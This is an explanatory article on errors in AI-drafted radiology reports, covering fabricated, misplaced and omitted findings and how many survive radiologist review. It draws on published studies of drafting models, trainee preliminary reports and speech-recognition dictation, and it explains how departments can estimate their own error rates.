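# Errors in AI-Drafted Radiology Reports: What Radiologists Catch and What They Sign

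## What an AI-drafted radiology report is and how an error gets signed

A radiology report is the written account of a medical image such as an X-ray or a CT scan. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading these images, writes it for whoever ordered the examination, and that person often relies on the report to treat the patient without studying the images. In the last few years, hospitals and companies have begun to use AI systems that draft the report directly from the image. The radiologist compares the draft with the images, edits it and signs it. The radiologist is then responsible for every sentence in the report, including any false ones left from the draft.

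Most of a report's content is in two sections, the findings and the impression. The findings section describes the image region by region. On a chest X-ray, it covers the lungs, the pleura (the lining around them), the heart, the bones, and any tubes or wires. The impression is the short summary at the end, with the likely diagnosis and sometimes advice on what to do next. Rad AI's *First Peer-Reviewed Study to Evaluate AI-Generated Impressions Demonstrates Radiologist Preference* (2026) calls the impression the most critical component of the report. Rad AI has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells software that writes impressions, but a busy emergency doctor may indeed read little else. The same error can appear in both sections, so a radiologist who deletes a false finding from the findings section has to remember to delete it from the impression too.

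Without AI, most radiologists look at the images and the clinical history, then dictate a report, which speech recognition turns into text. Most start from a template that has a heading for each region and often a stock normal sentence under it ("Heart size is normal"), and they replace the sentences that do not fit. In teaching hospitals, a trainee may write a preliminary report, which a senior radiologist verifies and corrects. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) likens the AI draft to this trainee report. That seems right as a description of the task, since in both cases the radiologist who signs has to find the errors in text someone else wrote.

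### Drafts from images and drafts from dictation

Vendors use "AI reporting" for software that does quite different jobs. Some of it works only on the radiologist's own words. One example is Mosaic Reporting, from a subsidiary of the large American practice Radiology Partners. The radiologist describes findings in any order, and the software puts each one in the right section and drafts the impression, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*. Because the radiologist has looked at the images before any text exists, he or she can notice a garbled or missing sentence by comparing the text with what he or she has just said.

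Software that drafts from the image reverses the order by producing text before any radiologist has looked, so the only thing to check the text against is the image. The Mosaic product can also work this way, taking in findings drafted by an experimental vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and produces text) from the company's laboratory, Cognita. So a manager will learn more by asking whether the text appears before or after the radiologist has looked than by asking whether a department "uses AI reporting".

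A few products are harder to classify. *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a product that collects findings from other AI models chosen by the practice and writes them into the radiologist's own template. According to its maker, a2z Radiology AI, a2z-Drafter looks for 182 findings on CT scans and produces a list that the hospital's reporting system can turn into draft text. For the reviewer, both amount to drafts from images, since no radiologist has looked at the study when the text appears. But their errors probably differ somewhat from those of a model that writes free prose. A product that works from a fixed list will always omit any finding not on the list, which a department can at least know in advance.

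The distinction also matters in US regulation. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reported that updated, non-binding Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance could allow software that summarises a radiologist's own findings, while software that analyses images directly remains a regulated medical device.

### Regulatory status in the United States

Companies may not sell software that drafts reports from images in the United States until the FDA authorises it, and the agency had authorised none as of June 2026, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). Three companies have announced a "breakthrough device" designation for such software: Cognita in March 2026, as reported in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026); Aidoc in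 June, for a chest X-ray tool named First Read; and Harrison.ai in late November. Under the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, designation gives a company more contact with agency staff during development and a prioritised review, but the device must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness before it is authorised. By the end of 2025 the agency had granted 1,246 designations and only 185 marketing authorisations to devices in the programme. A designation can also be narrower than the product. Aidoc (2026) notes that its own covers four life-threatening findings, although First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly. Company announcements up to early December 2026 show no authorisations since June. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes the company's device as investigational, and Mosaic Clinical Technologies used the same label for the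 Cognita models in November. In December, a2z Radiology AI (2026) stated that a2z-Drafter, which is certified for sale in the European Union, has no FDA clearance and is not on sale in the United States. Buyers should confirm a product's status on the FDA's own list of AI-enabled devices and check what any reported clearance covers. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), for instance, describes a product cleared to detect and mark four categories of abnormality, not to draft reports. American radiologists who work with image-based drafts from these experimental systems do so under research protocols, as at Northwestern and Radiology Partners.

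### One chest X-ray, from acquisition to signature

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and the doctor orders a chest X-ray. This example follows the steps of the system that Huang and colleagues built and ran at Northwestern, a group of 12 hospitals.

The radiographer takes the images, which go into the hospital's electronic record. As soon as the acquisition is complete, a server receives them with the stated reason for the examination, the name of the procedure, one earlier X-ray for comparison and the name of the radiologist who will interpret the study. The software crops the images and fits them onto a single square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with the new images in the right half and the earlier ones in the left. The model generates the report text from this square and the short clinical prompt in about three seconds. The radiologist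 has much more information, because they can enlarge the original images and look up the rest of the patient's history.

The draft is then stored in the reporting software (PowerScribe, in this case) as fields in a template. When the radiologist opens the study and selects that template, finished sentences appear in place of stock phrases or empty headings. The radiologist looks at the images, reads the text and edits it. The design, as Huang and colleagues describe it, doesn't set the order, so radiologists may start with either the images or the draft. In Mosaic, radiologists instead confirm, edit or reject individual observations, and the software builds the report from the confirmed ones.

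Finally, the radiologist signs the report. The emergency doctor reads the impression and decides whether to start antibiotics. If someone notices a mistake later, the radiologist can attach an addendum (a correction to a signed report), but treatment may already have begun.

Louis Blankemeier, who runs Cognita, told Palmer that the radiologist stops dictating the full report and instead checks and edits statements, which he called "a very challenging problem" when reports are long. When a radiologist dictates, a false description of a pneumonia gets into the report only if the radiologist says it, but one that is already in the draft stays unless the radiologist removes it. This was always true of the stock normal sentences in templates, and AI drafts extend it to abnormal findings, including their side, size and severity. An untouched sentence also looks the same in the signed report whether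 the radiologist checked it carefully or skimmed past it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, makes skimming more dangerous.

### Fabricated findings, misplaced findings and omissions

Suppose the woman's X-ray shows pneumonia in the lower right lung and a small nodule in the upper left lung, half hidden by the collarbone. The draft could be wrong in three ways.

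A **fabricated finding** is an abnormality that the draft describes but the images don't show. An example is "Small right apical pneumothorax", meaning a pocket of air outside the top of the right lung, when there is no such air. To catch it, the radiologist has to check that spot for the thin line of a collapsed lung's edge and be sure enough of its absence to delete the sentence. This can be hard when the finding is subtle, because a skin fold can make a similar line. AI researchers usually call such errors hallucinations. The Northwestern team tested whether drafts could serve as an alarm for unexpected pneumothorax, and the radiologists' final reports confirmed one in 56 of the 78 studies that the system flagged.

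A **misplaced finding** is a real abnormality that the draft puts on the wrong side or in the wrong place. For example, the draft may say "Consolidation in the left lower lobe, consistent with pneumonia" when the pneumonia is on the right. To catch this, the radiologist has to compare the word "left" with the side marker on the film. The error is easy to miss because most of the sentence is true, and the white patch the radiologist sees matches the word "consolidation". The patient's right side also appears on the left of the screen by convention, which makes the sides easier to confuse. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and at locating them precisely. A wrong size, or the word "unchanged" for a shadow that has grown, needs the same kind of check, because the abnormality is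 real but a detail of its description is false.

An **omission** is an abnormality that is visible in the images but missing from the report. For example, the draft reads "The lungs are otherwise clear" when there is a nodule behind the collarbone. Because nothing in the draft points to the nodule, the radiologist can catch the error only by searching the whole image as if there were no draft.

Some drafts that omit a finding include a specific statement that it is absent, which a reviewer can check against the image. In the same Northwestern test, the system failed to flag nine studies in which a radiologist had found a pneumothorax and alerted the clinical team. All nine drafts included a statement that there was no significant pneumothorax. This would not have been easy to check, because in eight of the nine studies the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain.

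A radiologist who compares each sentence of a draft with the image has a fair chance of catching fabricated and misplaced findings, but this method does little to catch a nodule the draft doesn't mention. Training staff to "verify the draft" may therefore help them catch more of the first two errors but not more omissions. Studies also categorize errors differently, so their counts are hard to compare. The reviewers in the Northwestern study, for example, used the categories context, extraneous content and omission.

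### Survival rate and excess survival

The **survival rate** is the share of draft errors that remain in the signed reports. If a set of drafts contains 100 errors and 12 are still there after review, the survival rate is 12%.

That figure describes the review, but it cannot show how much harm the drafts do, because radiologists also make errors without any draft. **Excess survival** corrects for this:

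excess survival = survival rate − rate at which the same radiologists make the same errors without a draft

"The same errors" means identical errors on the same images, such as missing the same nodule or reporting the same non-existent pneumothorax. The table splits the 100 errors by type. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Error type | Errors in drafts | Left in signed reports | Same errors without a draft | Survival rate | Excess survival |
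|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated finding | 40 | 2 | 0 | 5% | 5 points |
| Misplaced finding | 20 | 2 | 0 | 10% | 10 points |
| Omission | 40 | 8 | 6 | 20% | 5 points |
| All | 100 | 12 | 6 | 12% | 6 points |

Of the errors considered here, omissions are the most likely to remain in the signed report, but the draft doesn't cause most of them. It causes an omission only if the radiologist would have seen the finding without it. For example, radiologists sometimes miss a nodule behind the collarbone even when they read without a draft. If this radiologist would have missed it anyway, the patient would have received the same faulty report without AI. If the radiologist would have seen it but stopped searching early because the draft looked complete, the draft caused the miss. Neither the signed report nor a log of edits can distinguish these cases. The only way to do so is to have radiologists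 read the same images without a draft, and even that shows the draft's effect across a group of readings, seldom in a single case.

When a fabricated finding in an AI draft remains in the signed report, the error can almost always be attributed to the draft. A radiologist working alone would very rarely report the same nonexistent pneumothorax in the same place, though a misleading skin fold might lead to that mistake.

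Excess survival is also a net figure. It equals (*c* − *p*)/*n*, where *c* is the number of errors that survive review but that the radiologist would have avoided unaided, *p* is the number that the radiologist would have made unaided but corrects when reviewing the draft, and *n* is the number of all errors in the drafts. It is negative when *p* is larger than *c*. The two extra omissions in the table could mean that the drafts caused two misses and prevented none. They could equally mean that the drafts caused five and prevented three, perhaps because radiologists who no longer had to dictate spent longer looking at the images.

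Neither measure counts the cases where a draft is right and the radiologist would have been wrong. Harrison.ai reports that in internal validation across 14 kinds of finding, its drafts included, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed. This is the company's own figure, and a radiologist may still delete a correct finding from a draft. But if the figure holds up, the benefit is real and has to be counted separately.

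The number of errors that reach patients depends as much on how many errors the drafts contained as on the survival rate. At a 12% survival rate, a thousand signed reports contain 12 errors from their drafts if the drafts had 100, and 60 if they had 500.

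## Estimating the errors in drafts before review

Suppose two departments each find six false statements in a month's signed reports, all left over from AI drafts. The first department's drafts contained 10 false statements, so its radiologists let 60% of them through, and the problem is its review. The second department's drafts contained 100, so its radiologists let 6% through, and the problem is its software. A manager can't tell these problems apart by counting errors in signed reports without also knowing how many errors the drafts contained before editing, and of what kind.

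Published studies give a rough idea of the errors to expect in drafts, but they need careful reading because they use similar words for quite different errors.

### Five models in one emergency department

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five models on frontal chest X-rays from 478 adults. The patients had come to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with a fever or respiratory symptoms, and each had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray. The models received only the X-ray, without the patient's history or earlier images. For each X-ray, three thoracic radiologists judged the five AI drafts and the report a hospital radiologist had written at the time, in random order and without knowing which was which.

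The judges used RADPEER, a peer-review scale from the American College of Radiology. Scores of 2b and 3b both mean a miss that is likely to matter clinically, with 2b for an understandable miss and 3b for an unacceptable one. The percentages below are shares of ratings (three per report), not of reports.

| Source of the report | Hallucination | Score of 3b | Score of 2b or 3b | Acceptable without edits |
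|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 30.3% | 43.5% |
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 0.3% | 5.3% | 20.3% | 58.2% |
| MedGemma (Google DeepMind) | 5.4% | 16.8% | 27.9% | 42.9% |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 11.0% | 43.0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 12.3% | 25.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft Research) | 17.4% | 24.5% | 36.8% | 37.3% |

The hallucination column follows Lim and colleagues' definition, which covers only information that a single frontal X-ray cannot supply, such as a comparison with an earlier image, a detail of the patient's history or a measurement in centimetres. It does not include reported abnormalities that aren't there. For example, Lingshu's draft for one 66-year-old woman reported a breathing tube that she did not have, which Lim and colleagues label a false positive in their supplement.

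AIRead's rate of fabricated findings is therefore almost certainly well above 0.3%. The CT scans give some idea of how far above. Among the 221 patients whose CT showed no lung opacity (a hazy or white patch, as in pneumonia), AIRead's drafts reported an opacity in 65 and the hospital radiologists did so in 33. Among the 366 patients with no nodule or mass on CT, the drafts reported one in 46 patients and the radiologists in 11. Some of these findings will be real shadows on the X-ray with a harmless cause, and the software that extracted findings from the reports may have made errors, but the gap between these figures and 0.3% is too wide for that to explain.

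AIRead also missed fewer lung opacities than the radiologists did, 57 against 101 of the 257 that CT showed. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes the same pattern in a separate study of several patient groups, where AI reports were more sensitive and less specific than radiologists' reports. The RADPEER scale may favour such systems because it is worded in terms of misses. Lim and colleagues note that MedGemma did well on it with drafts that list one possibility after another, at a median length of 275 words, compared with five for the radiologists.

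The table is weak evidence that AIRead reads X-rays better than radiologists. Residents wrote about three-quarters of the hospital's reports, and board-certified radiologists wrote the rest during a national strike that added emergency shifts to their usual work. But some of the reports' authors may have seen the CT scan first, which would have helped them. The paper lists AIRead's maker among its authors' affiliations. AIRead is for research use only.

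The judges also disagreed about which drafts were bad. They gave AIRead's drafts 76 scores of 3b in total, and they split over 14% of the drafts, or about 67. Each split needs at least one 3b score, which leaves at most nine for unanimous verdicts, so all three judges can have given a 3b to no more than three of the 478 drafts. The published error rate of 5.3% is an average across the three judges. The rate would be about 14% if a department counted every draft with at least one 3b score, and below 1% if it counted only those that all three judges scored 3b.

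### The study with 8,580 ratings per source

An early version of AIRead was the subject of a larger study. Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, had four radiologists rate reports on 2,145 chest X-rays, which makes 8,580 ratings for each source of reports. A report was acceptable if the radiologist would have endorsed it as his or her own without changes. By that test 70.5% of the AI reports were acceptable, against 73.3% of the radiologists' reports and 29.6% of those from GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model that is now old. (The abstract once prints the number of ratings as 8,680, but only 8,580 gives 70.5%.)

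However, acceptance is a poor substitute for an error count. A radiologist can reject an accurate report because of its wording, or accept one that omits a nodule the radiologist also missed. A single verdict can also hide a mix of correct and incorrect statements. For one X-ray from the study, which AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* reproduced, the AI report correctly described a broken left collarbone that the original radiologist's report did not mention. But it also described a pneumothorax that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and referred to a CT scan that the model had never received.

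A systematic review of 101 studies, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, also reports error counts from this study. It gives false-positive findings in 11.3% of ratings for AI reports and 9.7% for radiologists' reports, and false-negative findings in 18.5% and 17.8%. But in its running text, the AI false-positive count is 1,527 of 8,580, which would be 17.8%. That number is the radiologists' false-negative count, apparently copied into the wrong place. The review's summary table has 971, which matches 11.3%. The original paper is therefore a safer source for these counts.

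Huang, Zhu and Ni also point out that four ratings of the same X-ray are not independent, so the study is less precise than it would be with 8,580 independent ratings. They judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias.

The early version of AIRead has a false-positive rate of 11.3%, and a later version has a hallucination rate of 0.3%. These rates measure different things, so comparing them does not show whether the model improved, although it may well have.

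### Building a local estimate

A hospital can't predict the errors in its own drafts from either study. *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* lists differences between institutions that can change a model's output, including reporting style, disease prevalence and how staff take images. The Seoul patients were also sick enough to need a CT scan, and two-thirds of them had an abnormal X-ray, which will not be true of an outpatient clinic.

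The department first saves every draft exactly as the model produced it, before a radiologist opens it. It then draws a random sample from all eligible examinations over several weeks, including nights, weekends and portable X-rays. Blank and garbled drafts stay in the sample. Studies often leave it unclear what happened to such failures. Huang, Zhu and Ni assessed 68 technical validation studies on this point and rated the risk of bias as high in 66 and serious in two.

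Random sampling matters because a sample chosen for variety answers a different question. *CPVB-RG* (2026), for instance, reports that radiologists judged 89.6% of a model's reports correct overall, but the researchers had picked the 135 cases to cover 14 kinds of finding, not to reflect how common each one is. (The 89.6% also includes reports with minor omissions. Only 60.7% were completely correct.)

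The rarer the errors, the larger the sample must be. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of them, from which the department can estimate that the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%. If the rate is 0.3%, the same sample has a 41% chance of including none. Finding none in 300 shows only that the rate is probably below 1% (the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). At three minutes a reading, 300 examinations with two readers take 30 hours of radiologists' time, so few departments can measure very low rates precisely. A random sample will also contain few rare emergencies. To learn how often drafts omit a pneumothorax, a department needs an extra set of known cases, and it should report that result separately from the overall rate.

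Two radiologists then read each examination independently, without the draft or the signed report but with the history and earlier images they would normally have. Each lists the abnormalities with their side, location and size. No one compares the lists with the draft until both are complete.

Many studies skip the unaided reading and show graders the report together with the image. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a careful version of this at the Mayo Clinic. Two senior radiologists and one resident checked each report sentence by sentence and marked every error as clinically significant or not, without knowing whether a model or a radiologist had written the report. A local estimate could borrow the sentence-by-sentence marking and also include radiologists' own reports as a human baseline. But graders who read a draft while they search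 the image may overlook what the draft overlooks, as a reviewer would, so they need to list their own findings before they see the draft.

The two readers will often disagree. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists who sorted the same AI reports into risk categories chose the same category for only 55% of them. A third radiologist should therefore settle each dispute, ideally by answering a neutral question ("Is there a pneumothorax at the right apex?") that doesn't reveal whether the claim came from a reader or the draft. The third radiologist should also check anything in the draft that neither reader listed, because both may have missed it. A later CT scan can help decide whether a doubtful shadow was real, but the department should not count it as a draft error when the CT shows something no one could have seen on the X-ray. In Seoul, CT showed fluid around the heart in 59 patients,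 and neither AIRead nor the hospital radiologists had reported it for any of them. Some disputes will have no answer, and the department should give its error rate both with and without them.

The errors then go into separate counts. The taxonomy in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) divides errors of perception into over-detection, mislocalization and under-detection, which correspond closely to fabricated findings, misplaced findings and omissions. A few rules prevent double counting and odd denominators:

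- A pneumonia on the wrong side is one misplaced finding, not a fabricated finding on the left plus an omission on the right.
- Omissions need two rates, one per 100 drafts and one per 100 abnormalities present. A model that misses half of all nodules will look fine on the first if few patients have nodules.
- A reference to a CT scan that the model never received fits none of the three categories and needs a line of its own.

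Each error also needs a grade for clinical importance. In *RadMatch* (2026), radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they logged to be insignificant, even though the researchers had intended every error they planted to be significant.

Software that scores drafts by their similarity to a reference report can't replace the 30 hours of reading, though it would be far faster. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, ran one model on 3,000 public chest X-rays and found that closeness in meaning between the model's impression and the radiologist's barely correlated with the factual accuracy of the findings section. Clear writing is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In the Seoul comparison, Lingshu's drafts earned some of the highest marks for clarity but had the most 3b scores.

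### Why the signed report is a biased reference standard

Counting every difference between a draft and the signed report as an error is easy, but this method fails when the radiologist saw the draft.

In the previous section's invented example, the drafts contained 100 errors, of which 12 remained after review. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports finds only 88 errors, because the other 12 appear in both. The comparison misses a larger share of the errors that reviewers miss most, finding 38 of the 40 fabricated findings but only 32 of the 40 omissions. The estimated survival rate is 0% however many errors reviewers miss, because the method defines an error as something they changed. If they signed every draft unread, the method would find no errors. Edit distance, which measures how much text changed between draft and signed report, misses the same errors.

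The comparison can also overestimate the errors in drafts, because it counts a true finding as an error if a radiologist wrongly deletes it. Comparing drafts with reports from before the department used AI drafting avoids the first problem but not this one. For example, the AI's correct description of the broken collarbone would have counted as fabricated when compared with the original report.

An experiment outside report drafting suggests how much the choice of standard can matter. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in knee X-rays with and without the help of an AI classifier. The help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against labels from the public collection that had also supplied the classifier's training data. The gain was smaller (78.4%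 to 80.8%) and no longer statistically significant when the answers were scored against a panel that had seen neither those labels nor the AI's output. The panel's members often disagreed, and the second comparison used only the 27 of 50 images that they could classify, so it doesn't prove that the first result was false. But a standard that shares the AI's mistakes will tend to make the AI look more accurate than it is, and a signed report that started as the AI's draft is likely to share quite a few of them.

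### From an error rate to a daily count

Suppose a department drafts 500 reports a day and ten radiologists review 50 each. If 0.3% of drafts contain an error, the reviewers receive an average of 1.5 faulty drafts a day, and each radiologist sees one about every seven working days. If the rate is 10%, they receive 50 a day, or five each. With one error per faulty draft and the invented survival rate of 12%, the department would sign about one error a week in the first case and six a day in the second. This assumes that radiologists are equally alert in both cases, which they may not be.

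In Seoul, AIRead had a published hallucination rate of 0.3%, but its drafts also received a 3b score in 5.3% of ratings. At 500 reports a day, the first rate gives 1.5 drafts and the second gives 26 or 27. A department should therefore not base its estimate on a product's hallucination rate alone.

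## What review of trainee reports and dictated text catches

Radiologists were checking trainees' preliminary reports and dictation transcribed by speech-recognition software long before AI systems drafted reports. Researchers have counted what reviewers change in both, which gives some idea of how well a radiologist might check an AI draft, but they know much less about what reviewers miss.

### How hospitals check trainee reports

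At Nottingham University Hospitals in England, a trainee reads overnight emergency CT and MRI scans and writes a provisional report on each, which the patient's doctors act on straight away. The next morning a consultant (a fully qualified senior radiologist, called an attending in the US) reviews the report and amends anything they disagree with. If a change could affect treatment, the clinical team receives an alert.

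*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers three weeks of these reviews, with 993 scans, 11 trainees and 48 consultants. The consultants disagreed in some way with 144 reports (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6%) the disagreement could have changed the patient's treatment, and in 18 of those it might have affected the long-term outcome. The trainee had failed to mention a finding in 45 of the 56 cases and had described one wrongly in the other 11. Dean and colleagues sorted these errors into only two groups, so it is unclear where they would have put a fabricated finding. They found no documented harm to any of the patients in the next two years, possibly because the consultants had corrected the reports by morning.

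Rates elsewhere vary widely. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* gives figures close to Nottingham's for 1,250 CT scans at another teaching hospital. Slides from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2013) summarise a much larger study by Ruchman and colleagues at a community hospital. The lowest rate comes from Toronto, where Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013) asked emergency doctors to flag the trainees' errors (*Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*).

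| Setting | Preliminary reports | Any discrepancy | Serious discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham, overnight CT and MRI | 993 | 14.5% | 5.6% |
| Teaching hospital, CT | 1,250 | 14% | 6% |
| Ruchman and colleagues, emergency imaging | 11,908 | not given | 2.6% |
| Toronto, emergency imaging | 18,185 | not given | 0.15% |

The mix of scans explains some of the spread, and definitions probably explain more. Ruchman and colleagues counted discrepancies serious enough for someone to notify the patient's doctor directly. In Toronto a discrepancy counted only if an emergency doctor noticed the correction, thought it clinically significant and flagged it, which happened 28 times in six months. Nottingham's discrepancy rate was almost 40 times Toronto's, but the Toronto trainees are unlikely to have been that much more accurate.

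In the study by Ruchman and colleagues, about 93% of the major discrepancies had no significant negative effect on the patient. But corrections can come late. In Toronto they came 8.6 hours after the trainee's report on average, and 19 of the 28 patients had already left the emergency department. An AI draft can't mislead a treating doctor overnight in this way if it stays inside the radiology department until someone signs it. But doctors who receive a trainee's provisional report know that a senior radiologist has yet to check it, whereas an AI draft gets no further check after a radiologist signs it.

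### What a discrepancy rate leaves out

All of these studies count only the errors that the attending noticed. An error that survives review is missing from the count, just as it would be in a comparison of AI drafts with signed reports. Suppose that *e* is the share of trainee reports with a serious error and *s* is the survival rate of those errors. The discrepancy rate is then:

*d* = *e* × (1 − *s*)

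Researchers observe only *d*. A rate of 2.6% could mean that 2.6% of trainee reports contained a serious error and attendings caught every one, or that 5.2% did and attendings caught half. The formula also assumes that attendings are always right when they change something, so the real relationship is more complicated.

Some studies add a second review, but usually only of cases an attending has already flagged. In *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, individual attendings decided which discrepancies were major, and the director of the training programme then reviewed those cases. This kind of review can remove discrepancies that were wrongly called major, but errors the attending missed are still not counted.

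A low discrepancy rate is therefore hard to interpret. AuntMinnie's *Can the editing process of residents' preliminary reports be improved?* describes an analysis of 15,659 pairs of preliminary and final neuroradiology reports from Thomas Jefferson University Hospitals. Attendings who read many cases made fewer edits than those who read few. They may have overlooked more errors or cared less about wording. RSNA (2016) reported that attendings disagreed with trainees on 0.5% of CT scans when an attending supervised around the clock, and on 2.4% when trainees worked alone. Trainees who can ask for help probably make fewer errors, but an attending who has already discussed a scan with the trainee may also be less likely to disagree with the report later.

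Radiologists disagree more when the second reader can't see the first reader's report. In *An Evaluation of the Quality of Plain Radiograph Interpretations by Radiology Trainees*, consultants read 508 X-rays without knowing what the trainees had written. They differed from the trainees on 31%, with major differences on 10%. Castillo, in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, summarises a study in which two readers interpreted the same head scans independently. They agreed in only 75.6% of cases, a lower rate than hospitals' peer-review programmes report. This gap is what one would expect if seeing a report makes the second reader more likely to agree with it, but the hospitals and definitions also differ, and some of the extra disagreements will be borderline calls on which neither reader is wrong.

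No published study seems to have tested this directly by having attendings read the same scans with and without the trainee's report. Nobody can therefore calculate how much more often attendings sign an error after seeing it in a trainee's report than they would make it reading alone. There also seems to be no study in which a third radiologist checked signed reports against the images and the trainee's drafts to measure what share of trainee errors remained.

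The closest evidence comes from Nanapragasam, Bhatnagar and Birchall (2018), who examined the 100 most recent cases from a neuroradiology department's discrepancy forum, a meeting where radiologists review reports that turned out to be wrong. Trainees drafted 18% of the department's reports, and consultants wrote the rest alone. But 52% of the erroneous reports had been drafted by a trainee and checked by a consultant. A trainee-drafted report was therefore about five times as likely to reach the forum as one a consultant wrote alone.

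Nanapragasam and colleagues think the likely cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A consultant who starts from the trainee's account may fail to see what it leaves out. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Scans from outside normal hours made up 18% of the department's work and 36% of the errors, and trainees may well have drafted many of those reports. But the scans may also have been harder, or the patients sicker. The forum reviewed only errors that somebody had noticed, so the total number is unknown.

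### What attendings change

Two recent collections of report pairs show in more detail how attendings change drafts. In *RADAR*, Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026) gathered 255 changes that attendings had made to trainees' reports on 50 emergency CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, compared each preliminary report with the final one. A radiologist then removed the model's mistakes and added the changes it had missed.

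Of the 255 changes, 171 (67%) added something to the report, 55 corrected a statement and 29 clarified one. A radiologist rated 19 of the 255 changes critical, 52 moderate and 184 negligible. An addition doesn't always mean that the trainee missed something, because the trainees who wrote the overnight reports were often checking quickly for urgent problems and leaving the rest for the attending to fill in.

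The same radiologist judged whether the images supported each change, and disagreed with eight. Another 27 changes were broadly correct but minor or redundant. So attendings sometimes edit a report without improving it, and a department that counts every edit as a corrected error will overestimate what its review achieves. Sun and colleagues also left out every change that concerned an earlier scan, because a single examination can't confirm it, so their figures don't measure how often attendings correct a false "unchanged", which is one of the errors to expect from AI drafts.

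Sun and colleagues built the collection to test whether AI models could judge such edits. The models had to decide whether the images supported an edit, how serious the underlying problem was and what type of edit it was. On a set that mixed real edits with deliberately false ones, the best model, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, got all three right 34% of the time.

The other, much larger collection comes from breast imaging. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, assembled 35,755 pairs of trainee and attending reports and had GPT-4o summarise the differences in a random 5,000. The most common problems in the trainees' drafts were unclear descriptions (35%), inconsistent terminology (32%) and leaving out an important finding that the attending included (28%). Missing or wrong scores on BI-RADS, the standard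 scale for how suspicious a breast finding is, came to 12%.

These percentages are rough. GPT-4o produced them from its own 5,000 summaries in a single pass, and nobody counted the errors by hand. Verdone and colleagues did compare the model's answers with those of four attendings on a separate set of 100 pairs. Its answers matched the majority on 90.5% of pairs for whether a finding was missing or added, and on 78.3% for whether the description was faulty. But nobody checked the reports against the images, so an omission that the attending also made would not appear.

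Much of the editing in this collection concerns wording, and some of it is a matter of taste. Some of the department's 18 teaching attendings give the size and position of every cyst, while others write "benign cysts in both breasts". AI drafts written in the house style would need fewer edits of this kind than trainee drafts do, so a department shouldn't conclude from lighter editing that the AI drafts contain fewer errors.

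### Errors left in dictated text

Unlike trainee reports, text produced by speech recognition can be checked against a recording of exactly what the doctor said. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) used such recordings to find errors that remained after signature.

The researchers studied 217 notes dictated by 144 doctors at two American health care organisations. Software had turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist had edited it, and the doctor had reviewed and signed it. The researchers made a careful transcript from the audio and compared the software's text, the edited text and the signed note with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through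 billing or litigation.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% came from the transcriptionists, who cut the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41. The doctors then cut it to 21. Yet others have cited the fall as strong support for having doctors review machine-written text. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), gives the two percentages in a passage on editing by clinicians and doesn't mention the transcriptionists.

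The doctors' step is the one that resembles signing an AI draft. The survival rate at that step was about 51%, though doctors can also introduce new errors while editing, which makes the figure approximate. For errors of every kind, the rate was 71%. These figures may overstate how many errors radiologists would miss. The transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors, and half of the notes waited almost a day or longer for a signature. By then the doctor may have forgotten the details, whereas a radiologist reviewing an AI draft has the image on the screen.

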